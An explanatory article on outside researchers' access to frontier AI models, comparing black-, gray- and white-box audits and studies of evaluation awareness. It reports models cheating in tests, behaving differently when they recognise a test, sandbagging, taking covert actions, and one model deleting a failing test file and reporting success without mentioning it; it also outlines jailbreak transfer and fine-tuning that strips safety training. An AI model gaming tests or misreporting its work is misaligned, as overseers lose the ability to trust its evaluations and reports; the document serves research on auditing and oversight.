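# Researcher access to frontier AI models and whose claims about model internals count

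## What access to a model means and what counts as a claim about its internals

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most are large language models, which take in text and continue it piece by piece, well enough to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them and usually keep the working parts on their own servers. Anyone with an account can send a question and read the answer. The company decides who may examine a model further, for how long, and what they may publish. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose working parts anyone may download and study.

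Arguments about researcher access to models tend to conflate the question of who may study a model, and how deeply, with the question of whose claims about it change what other people believe or do. An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the developer for a period, may produce a finding that nobody acts on, while a person with an ordinary subscription may publish one that the company has to answer.

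A model's ability to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, illustrates both questions. It matters because developers and governments judge models largely by how they behave in tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model transforms these lists and passes them to the next. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

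A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the layers compute from a particular input, so they change with every prompt. "Model internals" covers both, along with the structures researchers identify in them. Gradients measure how much a small change in a weight, an activation or an input would change a chosen result, such as the probability of a harmful answer. Developers use gradients to train models, and auditors can use them to search for inputs that make a model fail.

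Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers may hide or summarize this text. It can mention a test, but it is not a direct transcript of the model's activations.

### What each kind of access shows

| Access | What an outsider can do | What it can show about recognizing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see only the outputs | Whether behavior changes when the prompt mentions a test |
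| Gray-box | Use partial access beyond outputs, such as token probabilities, unedited reasoning text or limited fine-tuning (further training) | Whether the model writes about a test while it reasons |
| White-box | Read and alter activations, gradients or weights, directly or through a controlled interface | Whether the internals separate tests from real use, and what follows from changing them |
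| Outside-the-box | Examine training data, code, documentation and internal test results, and question staff | Whether behavior in tests matches the developer's records of real use |

The division largely follows *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), but authors draw its boundaries differently. Casper and colleagues count a limited view of activations as gray-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also proposes three graded access levels, and it classifies unedited reasoning text as black-box access. Readers who see the term "black-box evaluation" therefore have to check what the evaluators saw.

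More access is not always necessary. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, gives the example of a researcher who may need only inputs and outputs to find out whether an application produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes.

Behavioral experiments can also provide some evidence about evaluation awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line at the start of the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the rate to 7%. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. At most, it shows that announcing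 a test changes what this model does in this environment. It is harder to find out whether the model notices unannounced tests. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model directly is a poor method because the question itself signals a test.

Reasoning text can show that a model suspects a test without anyone having to ask it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. But a model may distinguish tests from real use without writing anything about it, so the absence of such remarks is little evidence that it can't.

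Learning how much the difference matters in practice requires comparing tests with real use, which depends on outside-the-box access. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly comparable real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better when they notice a test.

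Hsu and Arnesen's explanation depends on what the models inferred about the test's aim. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they inferred the aim correctly, and in 22.8% of attempts where they inferred the opposite aim, resisting malicious instructions planted in the task. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the comparison covered only six models. Still, an outsider with the full weights of all six could not have run it without the usage logs, which OpenAI holds.

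### Reading, altering and observing

Interpretability research explains a model's behavior by what happens in its internals. Its three basic operations are reading a representation (a pattern in the activations that carries some information), altering it, and observing the effect on the output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did all three with open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*.

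To read the representation they took 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ only in framing: one presents the exchange as real use, the other as an evaluation. At a given layer the researchers recorded the activations *a* at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

v = (1/16) × Σ [a(real-use version) − a(evaluation version)]

The vector v, scaled to length one, is a direction in the space of activations. A linear probe scores a new prompt x by projecting its activations onto that direction, a(x) · v, and a higher score means "more like real use". Heidari and colleagues tested this probe on real ChatGPT conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark. Its AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in each of six models. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen real prompt above a randomly chosen test prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1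 is perfect. The probe found a signal, but a very noisy one, and at several layers it did worse than guessing.

For the other two operations, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model was writing, which is called steering. A second language model then scored the text from 0, for no sign of evaluation awareness, to 3, for strategic adaptation to the test. Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's texts scored 0. Steering toward the evaluation side raised the average score by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In the fourth model they steered, Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular and many settings produced empty answers.

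Steering a model along the direction can make it talk about testing, but without steering, the direction is a poor predictor of such talk. Across individual prompts, the rank correlation between probe score and text score stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six models a random direction did better. A low rate of remarks about testing is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to detect the difference.

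### Four kinds of claim

People who say that a model "knows" it is being tested may be making a claim about what the model does, what its internals contain, what those contents cause, or what they mean. These claims require progressively more interpretation.

Even a claim about behavior requires someone to decide what to count. When peralice first skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the descriptions did not match the code.

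A claim about the contents of a model's internals also has to name correctly what a probe has found. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B in the standard way, to separate benchmark questions from casual user requests. Devbunova then had the casual requests rewritten in benchmark layouts, such as multiple choice. The probe classed 94.5% of these as evaluation, but none of a set of conversational test items, because it had learned to detect layout.

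A second probe, trained on data in which layout and purpose varied independently, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and caught all the conversational test items. This seems to fix the problem, but all the real-use prompts came from a single collection of chats, so the second probe may have learned to recognize that collection. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) treat such artifacts as a central concern in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and include controls for them in their study. Heidari and colleagues used matched pairs, which reduce the risk when building the probe, but their real and test prompts still differ in topic, style and length.

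Causal claims require an intervention, and the results can be unexpected. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their evaluation-awareness probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. They also tried steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many components to which researchers attach labels. The best of these features recovered 25%. Another, labeled as Japanese emoticons and cutesy text, recovered almost 22%, though its label doesn't explain why. A prompt suffix suggesting real deployment recovered 83%, and adding one requires only black-box access.

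Anthropic tried a related intervention on its model Claude Opus 4.6, inhibiting the internal representations of evaluation awareness and then repeating its behavioral tests. According to the passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some misaligned behavior increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse, while most other results changed little. The measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations Anthropic offered. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its test results suggest. Or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users.

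Claims about meaning begin at that point. Calling a model deceptive requires arguing that it represents the truth and produces something else in order to mislead. Attributing emotion or consciousness to it requires an account of those states that could apply to a program, which a probe score does not supply. Heidari and colleagues do not take this step, writing that their results do not by themselves establish strategic behavior under oversight.

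### Who makes the claims

Developers' own staff can combine every kind of access. Anthropic could therefore report that Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage, with modest effects on behavior so far. Outside researchers cannot repeat that measurement without Anthropic's help.

Contracted evaluators such as Apollo Research work under terms agreed with the developer. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, often depend on the developer's goodwill too. Charnock and colleagues note that both organizations had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI has acknowledged that the results of even its own automated auditors depend on the access and resources they have, as РБК-Украина reported in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026).

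Academics working on open-weight models need no permission and can publish everything, including their code, but it is harder for them to draw conclusions about the leading closed models. Heidari and colleagues, for example, studied models with between 7 and 49 billion weights, and applying their findings to the leading closed models requires further argument.

Ordinary users and independent researchers can test any model sold to the public, as peralice did. Some work from documents alone. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from Anthropic's published safety documentation that the company underestimated the model's evaluation awareness. NTIA says workers and unions also need suitable access.

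A model's output can also include claims about the model or its situation, such as "this is probably a test." These claims may be unreliable. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced them.

### When a claim counts

A claim counts if those who make decisions about a model must answer it or act on it, whether or not they accept it. The observable signs are a reply, a correction, a changed decision or a legal duty. This definition does not depend on whether the claim is true.

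Corrections give the clearest evidence of whose claims count. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's published score on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, from 83.97% to 83.73% after its improved detection pipeline flagged three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Because the evidence came from Anthropic's own pipeline, this correction doesn't show that outsiders' claims count at Anthropic. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company also listed several small errors it had fixed. Outsiders do correct one another. For example, peralice withdrew a post title calling Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid" after another researcher commented on the post.

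Evaluators with access may see no such effect. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, another LessWrong post, describes how Apollo Research examined an Anthropic model but could not produce meaningful results because the model's evaluation awareness was too high. The post criticizes Anthropic for recording this as a procedural footnote. Anthropic's disclosure is a weak reply to that criticism, but the critic could point to no decision that changed.

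Legal duties can concern either access or what follows from the findings. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as NTIA notes, requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but that does not by itself oblige a platform to act on what the researchers find. Casper and colleagues write that in some jurisdictions, a person harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, and what the explanation reveals may entitle that person to a remedy.

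## The case for letting outsiders see inside the model

Advocates of deeper outside access argue that some questions about a model's safety cannot be answered from its outputs, however many an outsider collects. In 2023 they were mostly concerned about research that academics could not carry out, but by 2026 their main concern was that models may recognize when they are being tested.

### What researchers lacked in 2023

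Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out which forms of access safety research needs. They collected 66 papers, of which 30 came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organizations, and 36 cited those 30. For each paper, they recorded the models studied and what the researchers could do with them. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

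Bucknall and Trager sorted researcher access into five groups: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and what they call "meta" access. Meta access covers training data, versions saved during training, families of related models, and facts about how the developer built the model.

Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models that the authors or their employers had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used openly available models. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied solely on a company's programming interface (API), which typically provides little more than the model's outputs.

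Seven interviewees, all academics, said that a lack of access often decided whether they took on a project. Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager give the example of an author who assumed that a model had been trained on human feedback and explained its behavior on that basis. After publication, several credible sources told the author that it hadn't, which removed the basis for the explanation.

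The findings on evaluation gave less support for deep access. Interviewees thought that sampling outputs was enough for many evaluations at the time, though perhaps not for evaluating future models. They agreed that interpretability needs nearly complete access, but one was "fairly confident that no current interpretability agenda is far enough along" to support confident claims about safety. Another compared the field to neuroscience, which they thought had made hardly any progress in 30 years on how the brain works.

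Bucknall and Trager therefore recommended that companies build research APIs that offer token probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning, families of related models and more information about the models. They did not include reading activations among the core features, but expected it to become important if interpretability matured.

### The arguments against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues made a broader case in 2024, with five arguments against audits that rely on queries alone.

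A language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and tends to miss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a different behavior. An auditor with access to the model's internals can search more systematically by using gradients. This works best on images. Text is harder because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found approximations. They can also skip the input and alter the activations directly, which is called a latent-space attack. Casper and colleagues argue that a model that withstands such attacks offers stronger assurance. A model that fails may still be safe in practice, because perhaps no real prompt would produce those activations.

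Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box searches on open-weight models. Researchers found a prompt that broke the open model and then tried it on the closed one. Outsiders can therefore benefit from white-box search without white-box access to their target, but only when the attack transfers. Casper and colleagues also concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

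An AI product usually contains more than a model, and may include filters that screen inputs and outputs. An auditor who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it. If a filter did, the model itself may still be dangerous. A developer can solve this problem by letting auditors turn off the filters, without giving them access to the model's internals.

Black-box audit results also depend on which questions the auditor asks. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Developers who know the tests can make this worse by correcting the tested answers without fixing the flaw. Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem, except that the model itself changes its behavior when it recognizes a test.

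The fourth argument is that black-box methods, which change an input and observe how the decision changes, often fail to identify what caused the decision. Someone who wants to hide the real reason for a harmful decision can also exploit these methods to produce a misleading explanation.

Finally, a black-box audit may reveal a failure without showing how to fix it. The developer can train the model on the examples it failed on, but this may not fix the cause. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Auditors can therefore use fine-tuning to look for harmful abilities that training has hidden but not removed.

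Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, to show what white-box access would add. An auditor limited to queries can only compare the answers a model gives to conservatives and liberals, but one with access to activations can also test whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from them. If it can't, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. The reasoning is sound, but the classifier would rarely fail, since a capable model will almost always represent something the user has just told it. If the classifier succeeded, that would only show that the model has the information, not that it panders.

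Outside-the-box access helps researchers answer different questions. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Auditors who know what a developer has already tested can also focus on what it hasn't.

### How evaluation awareness undermines a test

The evaluator Apollo Research makes the current version of the case in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. Apollo is mainly concerned with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Deception is one way this could happen, and a deceptive model has a reason to behave well when it recognizes a test.

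A little arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose a model recognizes a share *q* of an evaluator's test cases. It misbehaves at rate *a* in the cases it recognizes and at rate *b* in the others. The evaluator observes

observed rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If a model recognizes 80% of the test cases as tests, and misbehaves in 2% of those and 20% of the rest, the observed rate is 5.6%. In real use, if it never suspects a test and the tasks are otherwise similar, the rate is 20%. A model that recognized no tests and misbehaved 5.6% of the time everywhere would produce the same test result. Running more tests makes the 5.6% estimate more precise but doesn't distinguish the two models.

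With deeper access, researchers can read the reasoning text or the activations to help estimate *q*. Altering the text or activations can push *q* toward zero, which moves the observed rate toward *b*. The argument does not require *a* to be lower than *b*. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, models did worse in the test than in real use, so that test gave the wrong rate too.

In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo altered the reasoning text of OpenAI's model o3 and measured how often the model took covert actions, in which it withholds or distorts relevant information. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that the written speculation affected o3's behavior, and an ordinary customer couldn't have produced it. But the experiment required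 editing text rather than activations, so on its own it supports giving researchers more limited access than white-box access.

Text editing can't reach awareness that a model never writes down. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview, using probes and a tool called an activation verbalizer, which translates activations into sentences. Apollo Research cites the result as 6.5% unverbalized awareness against 0.8% verbalized. The fuller breakdown in *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's system card, is less tidy. The figures refer to turns in Anthropic's automated behavioral audits:

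| What Anthropic found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous signs in the internals | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the internals only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

Someone reading only the text would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed most of what the internal tools detected, which was awareness in 6.8% of turns. But more turns were ambiguous than clear, so the true share could be well above or below 6.8%.

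Anthropic also inhibited three internal directions related to evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated its behavioral audits. The model wrote less often about being tested, and misaligned behavior increased moderately. Inhibiting random directions, as a control, had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

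Even with its awareness of being evaluated inhibited, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any steering. The original tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was, but this method found nothing drastic that they had missed. The comparison with the older models is not quite even, however, because only Mythos Preview's results were corrected for evaluation awareness.

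The problem persists in later models. Anthropic says that rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 are significant and that the model does not always verbalize it. The company also reported "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in its summary of Opus 4.8.

Apollo asks that outside evaluators receive, at a minimum, unedited reasoning text, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safety measures, all relevant tools, and activations. If a company can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent control. More generally, it wants them to have every kind of access the company's internal evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

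The argument for the last request is the strongest. A company that found it necessary to inhibit evaluation awareness in its own tests can hardly claim that outsiders learn enough without doing the same. Apollo also says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. Anthropic's figures don't show that, though the assumption may be prudent for an evaluator who can't check. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it stands to gain from the access it recommends.

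### A scale for access

A company needs more than the terms "black-box" and "white-box" to describe how much access an evaluator has. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and the time available, and they combine the three into Access Levels 1 to 3.

At the lowest level of their scale, evaluators have no access before release and can test only the commercial product with its filters on. Their black-box category is generous and includes versions saved during training, "helpful-only" versions that weren't trained to refuse harmful requests, unedited reasoning text, and the ability to turn filters off. Gray-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model selects tokens, token probabilities, the filters' responses, and a limited view of activations. White-box access removes the limit on viewing activations and also lets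 evaluators study the filters separately and fine-tune with their own loss function, the quantity that training minimizes.

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure (minimal, substantial and comprehensive) for information about training data, deployment settings, the developer's internal evaluations and its safety measures. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure is an assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Substantial disclosure includes methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. Comprehensive disclosure adds the full reports and the transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave.

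What evaluators can do with their access also depends on how much time they have. In one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't build new tests or repeat those that went wrong. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much during that time that the evaluators end up describing a version nobody will use.

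| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, saved training versions, helpful-only versions, reasoning text, switchable filters | Fine-tuning on custom data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Full access to activations, gradients, logits (raw token scores) and filters; fine-tuning with a custom loss function |
| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics included, intended behavior, areas covered in fine-tuning | Nothing further | Detailed contents, selection methods, safety precautions |
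| Deployment | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and permissions | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Assertions about results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | List of measures, filter design and performance | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety datasets, rules for staff access |
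| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Level 1 offers basic assurance. Level 2 lets evaluators draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses and measure them more precisely. Level 3 lets them look for the causes of the model's behavior in its internals and check the company's results against the company's records. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards of access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

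One kind of access cannot always make up for the lack of another. An evaluator with only a week can make little use of extensive documentation. Token probabilities can partly make up for limited time, because they reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. But even an evaluator with the entire training dataset would find it very hard to detect a backdoor by querying the model.

Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They argue it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and that safeguards such as controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements can manage the remaining risks. Their case also has precedents, since companies have previously offered fine-tuning on custom data, adjustable sampling and log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government evaluators details of their filters.

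These precedents show that each element is feasible, but they come from different companies and years. They don't show that any evaluator has received the whole package for a new frontier model. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. They also worked from public information, so actual practice may differ from their account in either direction.

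Even if they are right, Level 2, the access that seems easiest to grant, would not satisfy Apollo. It includes the fine-tuning that Apollo wants but not activations, which come only at Level 3 and matter most because of evaluation awareness. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

### One evaluation at three levels

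Suppose an evaluator tests a new model on 50 practice networks to see whether it can break into a company's computer network unaided.

At Level 1, the evaluator runs the helpful-only version of the model with the filters off, and the model breaks into 10 networks. The reasoning text shows that few of the failures were refusals. The system prompt and list of tools show whether the test setup resembles the product, and the company states that its own results don't conflict with the evaluator's. The 40 remaining failures may be because the model lacks the skill, the evaluator's prompts are poor, or the model is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluator can report that the model can break into at least 10 networks, but not that 10 is its limit.

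Level 2 narrows this down. On one network, the decisive command never appeared in 500 attempts. If the model produces it with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of not seeing it in 500 attempts is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so its absence is weak evidence that the model can't produce it. With Level 2 access, the evaluator can calculate the command's probability at that point by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance matters if an attacker can try thousands of times. The evaluator then fine-tunes the model on solutions to other networks, after which it breaks into 24 of the original 50. Some of that gain may be new learning, but much of it probably reflects skill that prompting had failed to bring out.

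At Level 3, the evaluator can check whether any of the remaining 26 failures were sandbagging. It trains a probe on cases where researchers have told the model to underperform, inhibits the directions linked to evaluation awareness, and runs the test again. As a control, it also runs the test with random directions inhibited. If the score rises to 35 and the control has no such effect, the earlier estimate was too low.

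If the score stays at 24, the evaluator has learned less, because the model may have reached its limit or the evaluator may have inhibited the wrong direction. Nguyen and colleagues had told their model to underperform, yet steering with probes recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. The company's full transcripts, also available at Level 3, might help the evaluator decide between the two explanations if the company's own staff ever obtained a higher score.

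### The defense of black-box audits

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the trained model. Developers can produce very different models from the same data or the same procedure, so establishing how a particular model behaves requires access to the trained model itself. Cen and Alur conclude that a meaningful audit requires at least the ability to query it.

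Supporters of black-box audits also see practical advantages in them. Queries expose few trade secrets. Auditors can try situations that haven't yet arisen, and can use the same test on many systems, even after a developer changes the architecture. People being audited can misreport how they would decide, whereas the results of a black-box AI audit are, in Cen and Alur's words, "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, when it said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated.

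The guarantee is plausible for Cen and Alur's running example, software that scores job applicants, because such a program gives an application the same score whether an auditor or an employer submits it. In a narrow sense the guarantee also holds for a language model, since the same input produces the same range of outputs. But an auditor's inputs rarely match those in real use, and evaluation awareness is a sensitivity to that difference. The audit accurately shows how the model responds to the auditor's inputs, but not whether those inputs represent real use.

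Cen and Alur have a place for that question in their own framework, which treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Let *g(f)* measure how far system *f* exceeds what a rule allows, so that *f* complies if *g(f)* ≤ 0. An auditor who presumes compliance tests

H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 against H₁: g(f) > 0

and reports a violation only if the evidence is strong enough to reject H₀. To interpret the evidence at all, the auditor needs assumptions about where the inputs come from and what kind of system *f* is. Evaluation awareness breaks the assumption that behavior on test inputs carries over to real ones. Cen and Alur list as future work the problem of guaranteeing that audit evidence reflects a deployed system's behavior. They also say that black-box access is not always sufficient and cannot reveal a developer's intentions.

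If an audit starts from the null hypothesis that a system complies, failing to reject that hypothesis does not confirm compliance. The developer also has no reason to volunteer evidence, because the auditor bears the burden of proof. Presuming a violation instead gives the developer a reason to let the auditor see inside the model.

A defender of black-box audits can still reasonably reply that auditors should make unrealistic tests more realistic, and results from inside Anthropic support this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that rewriting test inputs to be more realistic reduced the evaluation awareness the researchers measured. But they measured it by reading activations. Someone who could see only outputs could make the same changes but wouldn't know whether they had worked.

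### What white-box access cannot guarantee

The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe is among the most ambitious tools for reading activations, and its design shows why its results need checking. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a text *z*, and the reconstructor tries to recover *h* from *z* alone. Training reduces the average squared error

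‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

so the text has to carry information about the activation. The finished versions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The error measures only how well the reconstructor recovers *h*, however, and a false sentence that helps it do so will serve as well as a true one.

The tool does produce false sentences. For example, it may report that a text about a historical dynasty names a particular king when the text doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such errors usually fit the theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighboring tokens. They cannot check claims about evaluation awareness directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes, so they showed instead that the tool reports awareness more often on tests than on real conversations. This is good evidence that the tool picks up something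 real, but it doesn't establish the correct rate. The 16% rate of unverbalized awareness that Apollo Research quotes from this tool could therefore be too high or too low.

Interpretability tools can also give conflicting results. Anthropic describes a training task in which Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model wrote nothing about grading, but the verbalizer's explanations referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens. A sparse autoencoder, the other tool Anthropic applied, showed no sign of one.

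Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because its references to grading were so frequent, and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may be right, but the instructions said that most of the model's reward depended on passing the tests. Grading was therefore part of the text's theme, and the verbalizer's errors tend to follow the theme, so these references may be errors too. Anthropic did not test whether the model's supposed awareness of a grader affected what it did.

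These problems limit what an evaluator with full access could promise. A probe may miss deception because it tests for the wrong pattern, and a positive result may reflect only a feature of the prompt, such as the layout that Devbunova's first probe picked up. Steering removes evaluation awareness only to the extent that the chosen direction captures it, and may disturb other things. Apollo argues that signals in activations are harder to suppress through training than written remarks are. This is plausible, but Apollo cites no experiment that compares the two.

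A finding that something is wrong with a model is easier to check than a finding that nothing is, because researchers know where to look next. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English prompt in Russian. The explanations Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. They then found prompts in the training data that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. An outside evaluator with access only to the activations could have formed the same suspicion, but would have needed the training data to confirm it.

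## The case for developers controlling who gets access

Developers guard few things more closely than the training data that would confirm such a suspicion. They generally accept that outsiders can help them check a model, but they want to decide who does so, when and how deeply, because a mistake can harm them and endanger other people.

### What a developer stands to lose

A model's weights are files, and anyone who steals a copy has the model without paying to train it. They can also remove the safety training with a little fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall the copy or switch it off.

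Trade secrets are smaller than model weights and leak more easily. A rival that learned how a developer selected its data and trained its model could build something similar without seeing the weights. Access also creates a risk of misuse, because evaluators who want to measure a model's dangerous abilities ask for versions with fewer safeguards, which criminals would want too. Sharing records of real use could expose people's medical, legal and financial problems. Each evaluation also takes staff time.

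*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, approach outside assessment. The Forum sees three uses for outsiders: checking the developer's own evaluations, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity. In all three, outside work complements internal work rather than replacing it. Developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so the developer decides when outsiders are involved and how deeply.

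The Forum says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. It accepts that assessors who use their own methods typically need more hands-on access than those who check the developer's work, and that a version of the model with limited safety training may help them. It presents this as a description of current and emerging practice, since no agreed standards exist.

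Much of the Frontier Model Forum's report concerns capacity. Repeating an evaluation takes time and computing power, and few people combine skill in testing models with deep knowledge of a field such as biological weapons. OpenAI made a similar argument after fine-tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate the worst that a malicious user could make them do. Because this took so many resources, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. That was a sensible way to save resources, but it provides less assurance because, as the Forum itself warns, a review of methods cannot catch errors in how the developer carried out the tests.

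### The RUSI taskforce

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines which risks come with which kind of access. For this project, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, drew on 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops in late 2025. They came from AI companies, evaluators, cybersecurity, government and civil society, and included Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2023 study of what researchers lacked, and Markus Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research. Google supported the project.

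The taskforce rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access makes the attack easier, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are some of the ratings:

| Access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
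|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | n/a | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | n/a | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | n/a | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | n/a | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | n/a | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

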